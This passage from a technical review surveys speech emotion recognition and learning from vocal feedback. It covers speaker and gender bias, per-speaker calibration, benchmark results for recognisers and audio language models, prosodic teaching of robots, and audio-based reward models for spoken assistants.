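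In *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ihori, Yamane and colleagues (2025) tested a recogniser on 79 Japanese speakers, using 350 acted clips of each. Choosing among seven emotions, it was right 90% of the time for the easiest speaker and 37% for the hardest, a difference too large for luck to explain. The researchers had asked the speakers to make their emotions as clear as possible, so the recogniser would probably be less accurate for many of them in ordinary conversation.

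### Men, women and other groups

Some of these differences are between groups of speakers. *CO-VADA* (2025) reports gaps in recall between men and women, ranging from 0.24 for sadness to 0.38 for happiness. Adding converted voices to the training data reduced the gap for fear from 0.28 to 0.23, but the gap for happiness only fell from 0.38 to 0.37. Of these emotions, happiness would be the most important to detect in a system that looked for signs of approval.

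Whether a recogniser does better on men or women can depend on the recogniser and the emotion. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) compared several methods across different collections of recordings. On happiness, one method scored 64 out of 100 for men and 48 for women, while another scored 52 for men and 64 for women. On sadness, the first method scored 46 for men and 66 for women. A developer therefore can't fix the problem with a standard correction that assumes recognisers favour one sex.

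Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, also found signs of gender bias in recognisers built on WavLM and HuBERT, another widely used speech model. They argue that standard fairness measures often overlook how demographic traits and a model's predictions depend on each other, so a recogniser that passes them may still be biased.

For other groups, it is clearer why errors are likely than how large they would be. Parkinson's disease, for example, often makes speech quiet and monotonous whatever the person is feeling. The table shows which mistakes a recogniser might make and whether knowing a person's usual voice would help. Its descriptions don't fit everyone, because people within each group vary widely.

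| Speaker | How the voice may differ | Possible mistake | Would knowing the usual voice help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adult | Rougher, breathier or shakier | Hearing sadness or anxiety | Mostly |
| Person with an accent that is rare in the training data | Different melody or rhythm | Hearing irritation in an ordinary statement | Yes, if the samples include questions as well as statements |
| Second-language speaker | Slower, with more pauses | Hearing reluctance | Yes, if the samples are in the same language |
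| Autistic person | More or less pitch movement than listeners expect | Hearing excitement or boredom | Partly, since feelings may also change the voice in unfamiliar ways |
| Person with depression | Slower, quieter or flatter | Treating a low mood as dislike of a reply | Partly, though the usual voice may change between episodes |
| Person with Parkinson's disease | Quieter and more monotonous | Missing pleasure altogether | Partly, though a narrower range leaves less to detect |

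If a user with depression sounds low after every reply, her voice carries little information about which replies were good.

### Calibrating to one person

How much an assistant gains by learning the driver's usual voice depends on how she differs from other people. A simple formula separates two kinds of difference:

cue = a + b × feeling + noise

Here, *a* is a person's usual level of a cue such as loudness, and *b* is how much the cue changes as the feeling gets stronger. For loudness, *a* is low in a naturally quiet person. *b* is close to zero in someone who shows little emotion, and *b* for loudness and anger is negative in someone who goes quiet when angry. The assistant can estimate *a* by averaging many ordinary recordings. To estimate *b*, it also needs recordings where it knows what the person was feeling.

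Knowing a speaker's average loudness helps, but it can't make a weak cue strong. In Koch, Bemmann and colleagues' recordings, 67% of the variation in loudness was between speakers. If a feeling accounted for 1% of all the variation, a correlation of 0.10, then subtracting each speaker's average would leave the feeling accounting for about 3% of what remained. The correlation would rise to about 0.17.

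Ihori and colleagues tested an emotion recogniser that received a few clips of each speaker, labelled by emotion, before it judged a new clip of that person.

| Examples from the speaker | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.4% |
| Four neutral clips | 69.9% |
| Four clips of different emotions | 73.8% |
| Six clips of different emotions, none matching the new clip | 74.0% |
| Seven clips, one for each emotion | 75.7% |

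Emotional clips helped more than neutral ones, probably because they can show how feelings change a speaker's voice as well as how it usually sounds. They helped even when none of them matched the emotion in the new clip, so an assistant might learn something useful about how a user sounds when pleased from examples of her being annoyed or surprised. But even after calibration, the recogniser was much more accurate for some speakers than for others. With seven examples, accuracy rose from 37% to 47% for the hardest speaker and from 90% to 96% for the easiest.

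Two other projects found similar benefits. *Audio2Face-3D* (2025), which describes a system that animates digital characters' faces from speech, found that adding one neutral clip of a speaker improved emotion recognition. Further training on one to three labelled clips per emotion improved it more. In *Exploring speaker enrolment for few-shot personalisation in emotional vocalisation prediction* (2022), two unlabelled clips of a speaker raised the CCC for wordless emotional sounds from 0.634 to 0.650.

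A real assistant would have trouble getting reliable labels. It could ask new users to say a few sentences in an annoyed or happy voice, but people may sound different when they act annoyed than when they are annoyed. When El-Tawil and colleagues gave their audio recogniser further training on actors' ratings of their own performances, its CCC for valence on the students' monologues fell from 0.26 to 0.04. This evidence is indirect, because the training used many actors and didn't calibrate the recogniser to any one speaker, but it shows that training on self-reports from acted speech can make a recogniser worse at judging emotion in ordinary speech.

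The driver's own answers would be a better source. The assistant could occasionally ask whether a reply was useful, then check whether her tone predicts her answers. It would need about 85 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level. For a correlation of 0.12, as found for arousal in the scripted phone recordings, it would need about 540 answers, each of which would already be a direct rating of a reply.

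## Benchmark tests of emotion recognisers and audio language models

A developer who can't collect hundreds of answers from each user will probably start with a ready-made recogniser and choose it by its score on a public benchmark. Most benchmarks count a recogniser's answer as right if it matches what listeners heard or what an actor intended. El-Tawil and colleagues' results suggest that a recogniser can do fairly well at this and still fail to track how speakers say they feel. A good score therefore doesn't show that a recogniser can detect feelings, though a poor score is a reason to doubt that it can.

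### How a recogniser is built

Recent recognisers mostly reuse large models that other developers have already trained on general speech and text, which leaves only a small part to train on emotion. Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, describe a fairly simple design. If it received a clip of the driver saying "fine", it would take these steps:

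1. A speech encoder, such as WavLM or the speech-recognition model Whisper, turns each short slice of the sound into a long list of numbers.
2. A small network processes these lists and averages them over time, so that one list represents the whole clip.
3. A text encoder, RoBERTa, does much the same with a transcript of the words.
4. The recogniser joins the speech list and the text list end to end, which engineers call fusion.
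5. Another small network turns the joined list into a probability for each emotion, such as 60% neutral and 20% sad.

Adding the transcript helped only slightly. On the podcast clips that Feng and colleagues used to compare designs, it raised macro-F1 from 0.383 to 0.402 with Whisper and from 0.376 to 0.389 with WavLM. The gain may be small because speech encoders already capture some of the words. The transcript of a one-word answer like "fine" adds little, and it could even mislead the recogniser because the word is mildly positive.

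The recogniser learns from clips that several listeners have labelled, so its developers must decide what counts as the right answer when the listeners disagree. The usual method takes the most popular emotion and discards any clip that doesn't have one. Feng and colleagues trained on the votes themselves. If three of five listeners choose "happy", one "neutral" and one "surprise", the target is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the recogniser's probabilities (q) are from the listeners' shares of the vote (p):

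Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

For this clip, the divergence is 0 if the recogniser reproduces the votes exactly. It is about 0.03 if the recogniser outputs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and about 0.31 if it outputs 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Training therefore penalises a recogniser for being much more certain than the listeners were. Training also used 15,932 clips on which listeners hadn't agreed, about 19% of the training data.

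Some emotions are so rare in podcasts that a recogniser could never predict them and still be right most of the time. The training data had 29,243 clips labelled neutral and only 1,120 labelled fear. Feng and colleagues gave the rare emotions more weight, and also made new clips by combining a clip of a common emotion with one of a rare emotion and averaging the annotators' votes for the two. The combined clips raised macro-F1 only from 0.401 to 0.404.

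In *MEDUSA*, Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025) built a more elaborate system from 14 recognisers, each with two or three encoders. Each recogniser combines information from its encoders at several stages instead of only at the end, and a final layer learns how much weight to give each recogniser's answer. On the researchers' own balanced test clips, the best single recogniser had a macro-F1 of 0.440 and the full system 0.472. Four recognisers that the researchers examined more closely averaged 0.421, but only 0.389 when trained on single labels instead of votes. Removing any other component they tested caused a smaller drop.

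The words mattered somewhat more in this system. Recognisers that paired WavLM with RoBERTa scored 0.425 to 0.440, while the better of the two recognisers that used no transcript scored 0.403.

### The Interspeech 2025 challenge

*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) summarises a public competition in which MEDUSA won the emotion-labelling task. The clips came from MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast speech in which at least five people rated each clip. The test contained 3,200 clips, 400 for each of eight labels: anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, contempt, disgust and neutral. Entrants received only the sound, so any system that used words had to transcribe them first.

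MEDUSA labelled 43% of the clips correctly, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. Its macro-F1 was 0.43, lower than the 0.472 in its developers' own tests, perhaps partly because they had used those tests to choose between designs.

More elaborate systems gained only a few points over simple ones. Feng and colleagues scored above 0.41 with a combination of three recognisers, and above 0.37 with WavLM alone, which would have put them in the top 30 of 166 submissions. Naini and colleagues highlight combining audio and text models as effective. Dutta, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *ABHINAYA*, also used large language models to interpret the words. Scores are improving. Feng and colleagues report that the best system in an earlier challenge with eight emotions had a macro-F1 of only about 0.35.

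Balancing the test stops a system from scoring well by answering "neutral" to everything, but makes rare emotions far more common than in ordinary speech. On the unbalanced clips that Feng and colleagues used during development, their combination of three recognisers was right 57% of the time, though its macro-F1 was only 0.43. About 29% of the clips with one of the eight labels were neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have been right about half as often. A developer could report the accuracy of a good podcast recogniser as either 43% or 57%, depending on the mix of clips.

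Neither figure measures how often a recogniser mistakes a pleasant emotion for an unpleasant one, which is the mistake that would matter most for a system learning what users like. Confusing contempt with disgust would do much less harm, but it lowers a benchmark score just as much.

### Annotator disagreement and discarded clips

The organisers made the test easier by leaving out clips on which listeners disagreed. *MATER* (2025), which describes another entry, notes that the data for this task excludes these clips and those labelled "other". Disagreement among listeners is common. Chou (2024), in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, calculated how many clips researchers lose from several collections under two common rules. The majority rule keeps a clip only if one emotion received more than half of the votes, while the plurality rule keeps it if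 one emotion received more votes than any other.

| Collection | Clips lost under the majority rule | Clips lost under the plurality rule |
|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast (podcast speech) | 45% | 20% |
| CREMA-D (actors reading set sentences) | 36% | 9% |
| IEMOCAP (actors performing dialogues) | 31% | 25% |

Clips on which no emotion received more than half of the votes are harder for recognisers as well as for people. Chou trained a recogniser on the CREMA-D clips that had a majority emotion. Its macro-F1 was 0.591 on test clips with a majority and 0.381 on those without one. A researcher who tested only on majority clips would report the higher figure.

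Omidi and Hansen (2026), in *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty*, found a similar drop on a newer release of MSP-Podcast, which contains 267,905 clips from 3,641 speakers. They measured disagreement between listeners by entropy, scaled from 0 when all listeners give the same answer to 1 when their answers are spread evenly over all nine labels. A 3-2 split among five listeners scores about 0.31, and a 2-1-1-1 split scores about 0.61. Omidi and Hansen's scores differ slightly from these because they also counted any secondary emotions that listeners had marked. On one of the two test sets, a recogniser trained on single labels had a macro-F1 of 32.7% for clips with low disagreement, 24.3% for medium disagreement and 14.5% for high disagreement. About a quarter of the clips in that test set had an entropy above 0.6.

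Training on listeners' votes brought the recogniser's probabilities closer to those votes, reducing the average divergence from 1.67 to as little as 0.76. But none of the methods Omidi and Hansen tried raised macro-F1 above about 18% on the clips with high disagreement. They point out that this score is partly unfair, because it counts only one answer as right even when listeners gave several. If two listeners hear anger, two hear sadness and one hears nothing in particular, a recogniser that answers "sad" isn't clearly wrong.

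Chou therefore proposes keeping every clip and accepting more than one emotion as correct. With four possible emotions, any emotion with more than a quarter of the votes counts. In the example above, anger and sadness each have 40% of the votes, so the recogniser should report both. This makes the test more realistic, but its scores aren't comparable with those from single-label tests.

Listeners disagree about the emotion in even a typical podcast clip. The median entropy in the test set that Omidi and Hansen split into three groups was 0.45. That is slightly more disagreement than if five listeners had split three, one and one among three emotions, which would score 0.43.

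With labels this uncertain, even an excellent recogniser couldn't score close to 100%. More votes per clip would make the most popular answer more stable, but they wouldn't resolve ambiguous clips.

### Scores on acted recordings

People can agree closely about acted emotions. Two annotators labelled *EmoTale* (2025), a collection of acted Danish speech from 18 people, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 with each other. Their kappas with the emotions the speakers were supposed to express were 0.75 and 0.85. Agreement was lower for Giordano and colleagues' Italian clips, which were also acted.

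Recognisers generally do better on acted speech than on podcasts. The best average recall on the Italian clips, 82.5%, was nearly twice MEDUSA's accuracy on podcasts, but the systems and languages also differed. Chou's results allow a closer comparison because the same recogniser design was trained and tested separately on each collection.

| Collection | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| CREMA-D (actors reading set sentences) | 0.591 |
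| IEMOCAP (actors performing dialogues) | 0.269 |
| MSP-Podcast (podcast speech) | 0.184 |

These collections used different sets of emotions and different rules for discarding clips, so the exact gaps between their scores don't mean much. The low score for IEMOCAP suggests that emotions aren't always easy to recognise even in acted speech. In CREMA-D, 91 actors each tried to convey a named emotion while saying one of 12 set sentences. IEMOCAP's actors performed scripted and improvised dialogues, so they had a scene to play as well as an emotion to show. The driver's conversation with her assistant is more like a dialogue than a set sentence, and she isn't acting.

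Some acted collections also have very few speakers. The Toronto Emotional Speech Set contains 2,800 recordings of just two women, who say "Say the word" followed by a different word each time. If a developer splits these recordings at random into training and test sets, both sets will contain the same two voices. A recogniser could then score well by learning how those two women perform anger, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it handles a new user. The widely used RAVDESS collection has only 24 actors. By comparison, an earlier release of MSP-Podcast had more than 1,500 speakers, according to *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026).

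### Audio language models and neutral words

An assistant built on an audio language model doesn't need a separate emotion recogniser, because the model processes the sound directly. But developers often make these models by adapting a text model to accept audio, so the models may rely on the words and make little use of the tone. A good score on ordinary emotional speech can't rule this out, because people often state their emotions in words.

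*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a benchmark designed to separate words from tone. It contains 7,939 multiple-choice questions about clips that last 3.5 seconds on average. Some clips pair neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", with an emotional tone. In others the words and tone match, or conflict as they do in sarcasm. The rest are laughs, sighs and other sounds without words.

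The researchers tested five models that accept audio: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Baichuan-Omni-1.5. The table gives the best score for each kind of clip when the models received only the sound. It also gives the score for always choosing the most common emotion, which is often higher than the score for random guessing.

| Kind of clip | Best model's score | Random guessing | Always choosing the most common emotion |
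|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional tone | 34.9% | 12.5% | 16.9% |
| Words and tone match | 42.4% | 6.7% | 26.5% |
| Words and tone conflict | 38.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Laughs, sighs and similar sounds | 22.7% | 12.5% | 32.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on neutral words, about twice the score from always choosing the most common emotion, so it was making some use of tone. But the clips were acted, and the speakers were trying to make the emotion clear. Single listeners identified the intended emotion in 66.4% of Giordano and colleagues' acted Italian clips, choosing from seven options. That is more than 30 points higher than Gemini's score, and the different recordings probably don't explain all of a gap that large.

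Tests that gave the models a transcript along with the sound provided further evidence that they rely on words. The transcripts of the neutral sentences contained no information about emotion, so a model that attended to tone should have scored about the same with or without them. With the transcripts, Qwen2.5-Omni's score fell from 34.0% to 19.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 41.7%, but its wrong answers were still mostly "neutral". When words and tone matched, Qwen3-Omni scored 38.7% from the transcript alone and 42.4% from the sound, which also contains the words, so access to the speaker's tone added less than four points.

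When speakers were sarcastic, the models often seemed to detect that the words and tone conflicted, but they labelled most of these clips as ridicule or frustration, whatever the speaker felt. Given only the sound, none of them did better than a program that always chose the most common answer. If a user says "oh, great" after a bad reply, a human listener would hear clear feedback, but these models might well get the emotion wrong.

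The results for wordless sounds are the most relevant to the driver's sigh. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15.7% on them, close to random guessing, and labelled most of the sounds neutral. An assistant with this bias that learned from users' reactions would miss feedback more often than invent it. Missing feedback is the safer error, but the assistant would still consistently learn more from users who put their feelings into words than from users who sigh or laugh.

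### Choosing a reply that fits the tone

Naming an emotion from a list is an artificial task, and a model could be bad at it but still respond sensibly to a user's tone. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, therefore asked models to choose the better of two replies, a method they call a counterfactual audit. Each item has two recordings of the same words in different tones, and two replies, one suited to each tone. The model receives one recording and both replies. Because the words are identical, a model that ignores tone will be right only half the time on average.

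The single-turn test has 378 items, and each recording contains one short utterance from a user. Miller and colleagues generated the speech with a text-to-speech model, after finding that the human actors in an existing collection often failed to convey an emotion clearly. The emotions came in four pairs: anger and sadness, surprise and sadness, surprise and neutral, and anger and surprise. None of the pairs included happiness, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can tell a pleased user from a displeased one.

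The multi-turn test is closer to what an assistant would have to do to learn from users' reactions. In one of its conversations, a user asks for a cheap seafood restaurant and the assistant can't find one. Several turns later, the user asks whether a guest house has clean bathrooms and gets a mixed answer. The conversation has two versions with the same words. In one, the user starts to sound flustered straight after the failed restaurant search. In the other, the user sounds cheerful until the last turn, after the answer about the bathrooms. The model must choose between apologising for the restaurant search and apologising for the unclear answer. To choose correctly, it has to work out when the user's tone changed and what caused the change.

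Miller and colleagues also ran an easier version of both tests, in which the model received both recordings and had to match each to a reply. The table gives results for 7 of the 11 models they tested and the median human score. The prompts told the models to focus on tone, or on when the tone changed.

| | Single turn, one recording | Single turn, matching two | Multi-turn, one recording | Multi-turn, matching two |
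|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% | 51.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7% | 83.1% | 53.0% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 86.0% | 54.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| Nova 2 Pro | 58.4% | 53.6% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 47.1% | 54.1% | 51.1% | 48.4% |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 53.2% | 54.0% | 49.7% | 47.2% |
| Median human | 63% | – | 90% | – |

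The other four models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4-Multimodal and DeSTA2.5-Audio. None of them scored above 60% with one recording in either test.

Gemini 3 Pro and people scored about the same on single turns, and neither did well. The seven students who took the test scored between 54% and 72%. One of the researchers scored 100% on 25 items, so the recordings contain enough information for a very attentive listener, or one who knows how the test works, to answer correctly. Without the instruction to attend only to tone, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell to 55.2%.

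In the multi-turn test, all five human listeners scored between 87% and 94%, while no model did much better than chance. People may have found this test easier than the single-turn one because they could compare the user's voice with how it had sounded a few turns earlier. This fits the finding that recognisers improve when they have other examples of a speaker's voice. The listeners could also read a transcript, but giving some of the models the same transcript made little difference to their scores.

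The Gemini models scored much higher at matching, which shows that they could often tell the two tones apart when given both. An assistant talking to a user never has a second recording of the same words in another tone, so a developer who relied on the matching scores would expect too much of the models.

### Perception, mapping and judgement

A model could choose the wrong reply because it misidentified the tone or because it didn't know which reply suited that tone. Miller and colleagues tested for each cause separately. In the perception test, the model had to identify the emotion in the recording. In the mapping test, it was given the correct emotion in writing and had to choose the reply. They called the original task, choosing a reply from the recording, judgement. They also tried having the model name the emotion first and then use its own written answer to choose the reply.

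| | Gemini 3 Pro, single turn | GPT-4o, single turn | Gemini 3 Pro, multi-turn | GPT-4o, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 76.5% | 59.0% | 88.9% of turns | 59.6% of turns |
| Mapping | 96.6% | 92.6% | 70.3% | 52.3% |
| Judgement | 65.3% | 53.8% | 51.6% | 49.2% |
| Two-step method | 74.3% | 56.1% | 61.9% | 49.3% |

On single turns, both models nearly always matched a given emotion to the right reply. GPT-4o's main weakness was perception, where it scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro identified the emotion much more often, but on 19% of the single-turn items it passed both the perception and mapping tests and still chose the wrong reply. Miller and colleagues call this a "Potemkin" failure, after the fake villages of Russian legend, because the separate tests make the model look more capable than it is.

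The two-step method recovered much of the loss, raising Gemini 3 Pro's single-turn score from 65.3% to 74.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 60.1% to 78.4%. A developer could therefore get better results by having the model write down the user's emotion before deciding how to respond. The developer could also check these written labels for systematic errors.

Even a perfect emotion recogniser wouldn't have solved the multi-turn test. When Gemini 3 Pro was given the correct emotion for every turn in writing, it still chose the right reply only 70.3% of the time, well below the human listeners. It had trouble identifying which of the assistant's failures had caused the frustration. An assistant learning from the driver's sigh would also have to infer what caused the feeling, and might attribute annoyance that began three turns earlier to its latest reply.

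Conversation length doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In an earlier version of the multi-turn test, where the user's tone in the last turn was enough to choose the right reply, Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.6% with the whole conversation and 75.4% with only the last turn. Its score fell to near chance on items where the right reply depended on when the tone had changed.

The models did no better when they rated each reply separately from 1 to 10 instead of comparing the two. The five models that Miller and colleagues tested this way scored between 48% and 52% on the multi-turn test. Reward models also rate one reply at a time, so a developer who used one of these models to score replies for training would mostly be adding noise on items like these. When comparing replies, some models usually chose whichever came first. DeSTA2.5-Audio did so 89% of the time and Phi-4-Multimodal 80%, though the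 right answer was equally likely to come first or second.

Most of the speech in the audit was synthetic, and for the multi-turn test Miller and colleagues kept only recordings that passed automatic checks, which included an emotion recogniser for most of the emotions. The tones were therefore probably clearer than those of real users. When they replaced the single-turn recordings with human speech, each model succeeded and failed in about the same proportions as before. The human scores come from small samples, mostly of 50 items per person, so the single-turn comparison between humans and models is rough, but the multi-turn gap is much too large for sample size to explain.

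Between them, LISTEN and the audit cover models only up to the Gemini 3 series, so their scores don't measure what the late-2026 generation can do. Newer models may well do better, but progress between the models in the audit was uneven. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the single-turn score rose from 60.1% to 65.3%, while the multi-turn score fell from 54.5% to 51.6%. A developer who wants to learn from users' reactions should therefore run the multi-turn test on the model they plan to use, even if it scores well at naming emotions.

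## Systems that learn from tone of voice or adapt to it

Systems may still be able to learn from tone despite low benchmark scores, because telling approval from disapproval in one familiar voice should be much easier than naming a stranger's emotion. A robot learned this way as early as 2007.

### A robot that learned to wave

Kim and Scassellati (2007), in *Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback*, describe how a tutor taught a humanoid robot called Nico to wave. A wave was a back-and-forth movement of the elbow with a certain size and speed, and Nico could choose among nine of them. After a wave, the tutor reacted aloud, and the system took these steps:

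1. A detector separated the tutor's speech from background noise.
2. A program measured 15 prosodic features of what the tutor had said.
3. A classifier found the three most similar utterances in earlier recordings of the tutor and took the majority label, "approval" or "disapproval".
4. Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, used that label to update its estimate of how good the wave was.

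Over many rounds, Nico learned the wave that the tutor wanted. The researchers had trained both the detector and the classifier on the voice of the demonstration's only speaker, so differences between speakers couldn't cause errors. Mistakes also mattered less because there were only nine options. If the classifier had been right just 70% of the time, with random errors, the majority of nine reactions to the same wave would still have been right about 90% of the time, but an assistant rarely gives the same person the same reply nine times.

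People will use an emotional voice with a robot without being asked to. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues had people talk without a script to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. The participants used intensely emotional tones, often spoke before the robot had finished an action, and changed how they spoke depending on how well it had done so far.

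Both habits mislead a learning system. If praise arrives early, a program that credits it to the last completed action will reward the wrong one. If the teacher's standards shift with the robot's record, the same action will earn different reactions at different times. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, questioned the common assumption that feedback depends only on the behaviour people are trying to teach, not on what the learner currently does. Users of an assistant may shift their standards too. After three useless answers, the driver might greet an adequate one with a warm "thank you" that she wouldn't give to an assistant that usually got things right.

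### Good actions and good situations

A reaction can reflect how good an action was or how good the situation is. Researchers separate the two with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action *a* in situation *s* and then acting as well as possible. V(s) is the expected total from acting as well as possible from the start. An action's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), so the best action has an advantage of 0 and worse actions have negative advantages.

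Suppose a robot is three steps from a goal worth 10 points, and each step loses it 1 point. V is 10 − 3 = 7. If the robot steps towards the goal, Q is also 7 and the advantage is 0. If it steps away, it will need five steps to reach the goal, so Q is 5 and the advantage is −2. Both steps have the same immediate reward, −1, so a teacher who says "no" only to the step away is responding to advantage.

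The driver's sigh when she hears that the only free slot is at eight in the morning may reflect a low V, because every honest reply leaves her badly off. A reply that clearly reports the slot may still have an advantage of 0.

### Fourteen teachers who could say only "yes" and "no"

Knierim, Mitra and colleagues studied whether a teacher's tone carries information about advantage in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024). Most earlier systems that learned from speech had ignored tone. One that they describe gained 50 points when it heard "excellent" and lost 50 when it heard "terrible", regardless of the teacher's tone.

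The researchers put 28 people into 14 pairs. In each pair, the teacher watched a robot on a grid and had to help it deliver a nut to a squirrel while avoiding three bombs. The teacher could say only "yes" and "no". The researchers told the teacher that a computer was listening, but the other participant was steering the robot. That participant could hear the teacher but saw only an empty grid. The researchers used a person because they had no algorithm that responded to tone, and they expected teachers to stop varying their tone if the robot ignored it, as had happened in early trials where the robot followed a fixed path.

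| Feature of the voice | Teachers whose "yes" and "no" differed | Teachers for whom it was correlated with advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness | 13 of 14 | 3 |
| Energy | 13 of 14 | 3 |
| Pitch | 7 of 14 | 1 |
| Length of the word | No clear pattern | 0 |
| Repetition of the word | No clear pattern | 0 |

Teachers said "no" more loudly than "yes". This may be partly because "yes" ends in a hiss, which is usually quieter than a vowel. Either way, if a system already recognises the word "no", measuring its loudness helps only if teachers say "no" more loudly when the learner does worse.

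Across all 14 teachers, neither loudness nor pitch correlated reliably with advantage. Loudness correlated significantly with advantage for three individual teachers, but the coefficients were 0.15, 0.25 and −0.25, so one teacher's pattern was the reverse of the other two. Energy isn't separate evidence, because it is nearly the same measurement as loudness.

Even the positive correlations may not come from tone. Before calculating them, Knierim and colleagues multiplied each loudness value by 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". A teacher who spoke every word at the same volume would still show a positive correlation if she said "no" mainly to bad moves. Few teachers showed one, which suggests that their feedback as a whole, words included, correlated only weakly with advantage. Timing errors may also have hidden a stronger correlation, since the researchers had to fill gaps in the logs of ten sessions.

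The learning test gave more encouraging results. Knierim and colleagues used TAMER, an algorithm that predicts how a teacher will react to each possible move and picks the one with the best predicted reaction. To allow for some delay in speaking, it divides each reaction among recent moves according to when they happened. One version learned only from the words, while the other also used pitch, loudness and energy, adjusted for each teacher's average, so that an emphatic "no" could count for more than a mild one.

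The researchers ran both versions on recordings of the four sessions with complete logs. For three of the four teachers, adding tone significantly increased the number of situations in which the algorithm chose the best move, but the average improvement across all four wasn't statistically significant. Because the algorithm learned from recordings, the test couldn't show how teachers would have responded to its choices.

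These teachers were signalling deliberately. Knierim and colleagues told them that the robot was sensitive to how they spoke, asked them to be as expressive as possible, and suggested imagining that they were talking to a two-year-old or a pet. The experiment therefore tested whether people can use tone to teach, and provides little evidence about feelings that people reveal unintentionally. The driver's sigh also comes without a "yes" or "no" to clarify its meaning.

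Tone might be more useful to the assistant than it was in Knierim and colleagues' study, because the teachers there could express approval in words and had less need to show it in their tone. People who never comment on a reply might reveal more in their voices, but this would need to be tested separately.

### Tone in video-game demonstrations

In a separate study, Knierim and colleagues recorded one person playing three Atari games for ten minutes each while saying "yes" and "no". The player knew that a learning system able to detect pitch and intensity would use the recordings. Here pitch, rather than loudness, was related to reward. In all three games, a higher-pitched "yes" tended to accompany larger gains and a higher-pitched "no" larger losses, though neither correlation was significant in Ms. Pac-Man.

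The researchers used this pattern to train a reward model. The original method, T-REX, trains the model by comparing stretches of play already known to be better or worse. The new version also compares stretches in which the player said the same word and pushes their predicted rewards closer together, more strongly when the word had a similar pitch in both.

| Game | Average score without speech | Average score with speech |
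|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414 | 663 |
| Seaquest | 679 | 704 |
| Space Invaders | 1,235 | 1,781 |

It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from tone. The comparison was between no speech and speech with both words and pitch, so the words alone might have produced most of the gain. Each score is also the best of three training runs, and all of the speech came from one person.

### How reward models score spoken replies

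Developers of voice assistants mostly use a different kind of reward. A reward model that receives only a transcript can't distinguish a gentle tone from a mocking one in a reply to an exhausted user, so several research groups have built reward models that process the conversation's audio.

In *WavReward*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained the audio language model Qwen2.5-Omni on 30,000 simulated exchanges between a user and a chatbot. Human experts scored each exchange from 1 to 5. Replies with unreasonable content got the lowest score, those with suitable content in the wrong tone scored higher, and only those with both the right content and the right tone could get the top score. For example, if a user asks for a cheerful introduction to US history, an accurate but angry one loses points.

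During training, the model writes out its reasoning and then predicts the experts' score. It earns a reward for being close:

10 × exp(−(p − g)² / 2σ²)

Here *p* is the predicted score, *g* is the experts' score, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. If σ is 1, the reward is 10 for an exact prediction, 6.1 for an error of one point, and 1.4 for an error of two points. The model makes several predictions for each exchange, and training makes the better ones more likely. The model's accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 55.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

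In *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on pairs of conversations instead of scores. Most pairs matched a real recording with synthetic speech of the same words, and the real recording always counted as better. In the other 2,500 pairs, both versions were synthetic, and a script rewritten with fillers and sentence fragments counted as better than a formal one. Training used the usual logistic formula for preferences, plus a penalty that kept scores centred on zero. Without that penalty, the model might learn to give high scores to clean studio sound.

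The resulting model chose the real recording over the synthetic one 96.6% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This measures how well it identifies natural human speech, not whether users prefer such speech from an assistant. The driver, for example, may not want fillers and fragments when she asks about her calendar.

The emotion reward in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* compares each reply with a human speaker's reply in a recorded telephone call. The two replies in each training pair have identical words, so the reward can affect only how the system says them. When the system was trained on this reward alone, its average rank for emotional similarity improved from 2.29 to 1.98, where 1 is best. The test used the same emotion encoder that had selected the training pairs, so this improvement may partly reflect that encoder's quirks. When the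 researchers combined the emotion reward with rewards for content, sound quality and intelligibility, the rank worsened to 3.00. They suspect that the content reward encouraged safe, generic replies with less emotion.

| Reward | Material for training | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| WavReward | Simulated exchanges scored by experts | Suitable content in a suitable tone |
| SDiaReward | Real and synthetic conversations | Natural speech and an informal style |
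| Emotion reward | Recorded calls between people | Emotion similar to a human speaker's |

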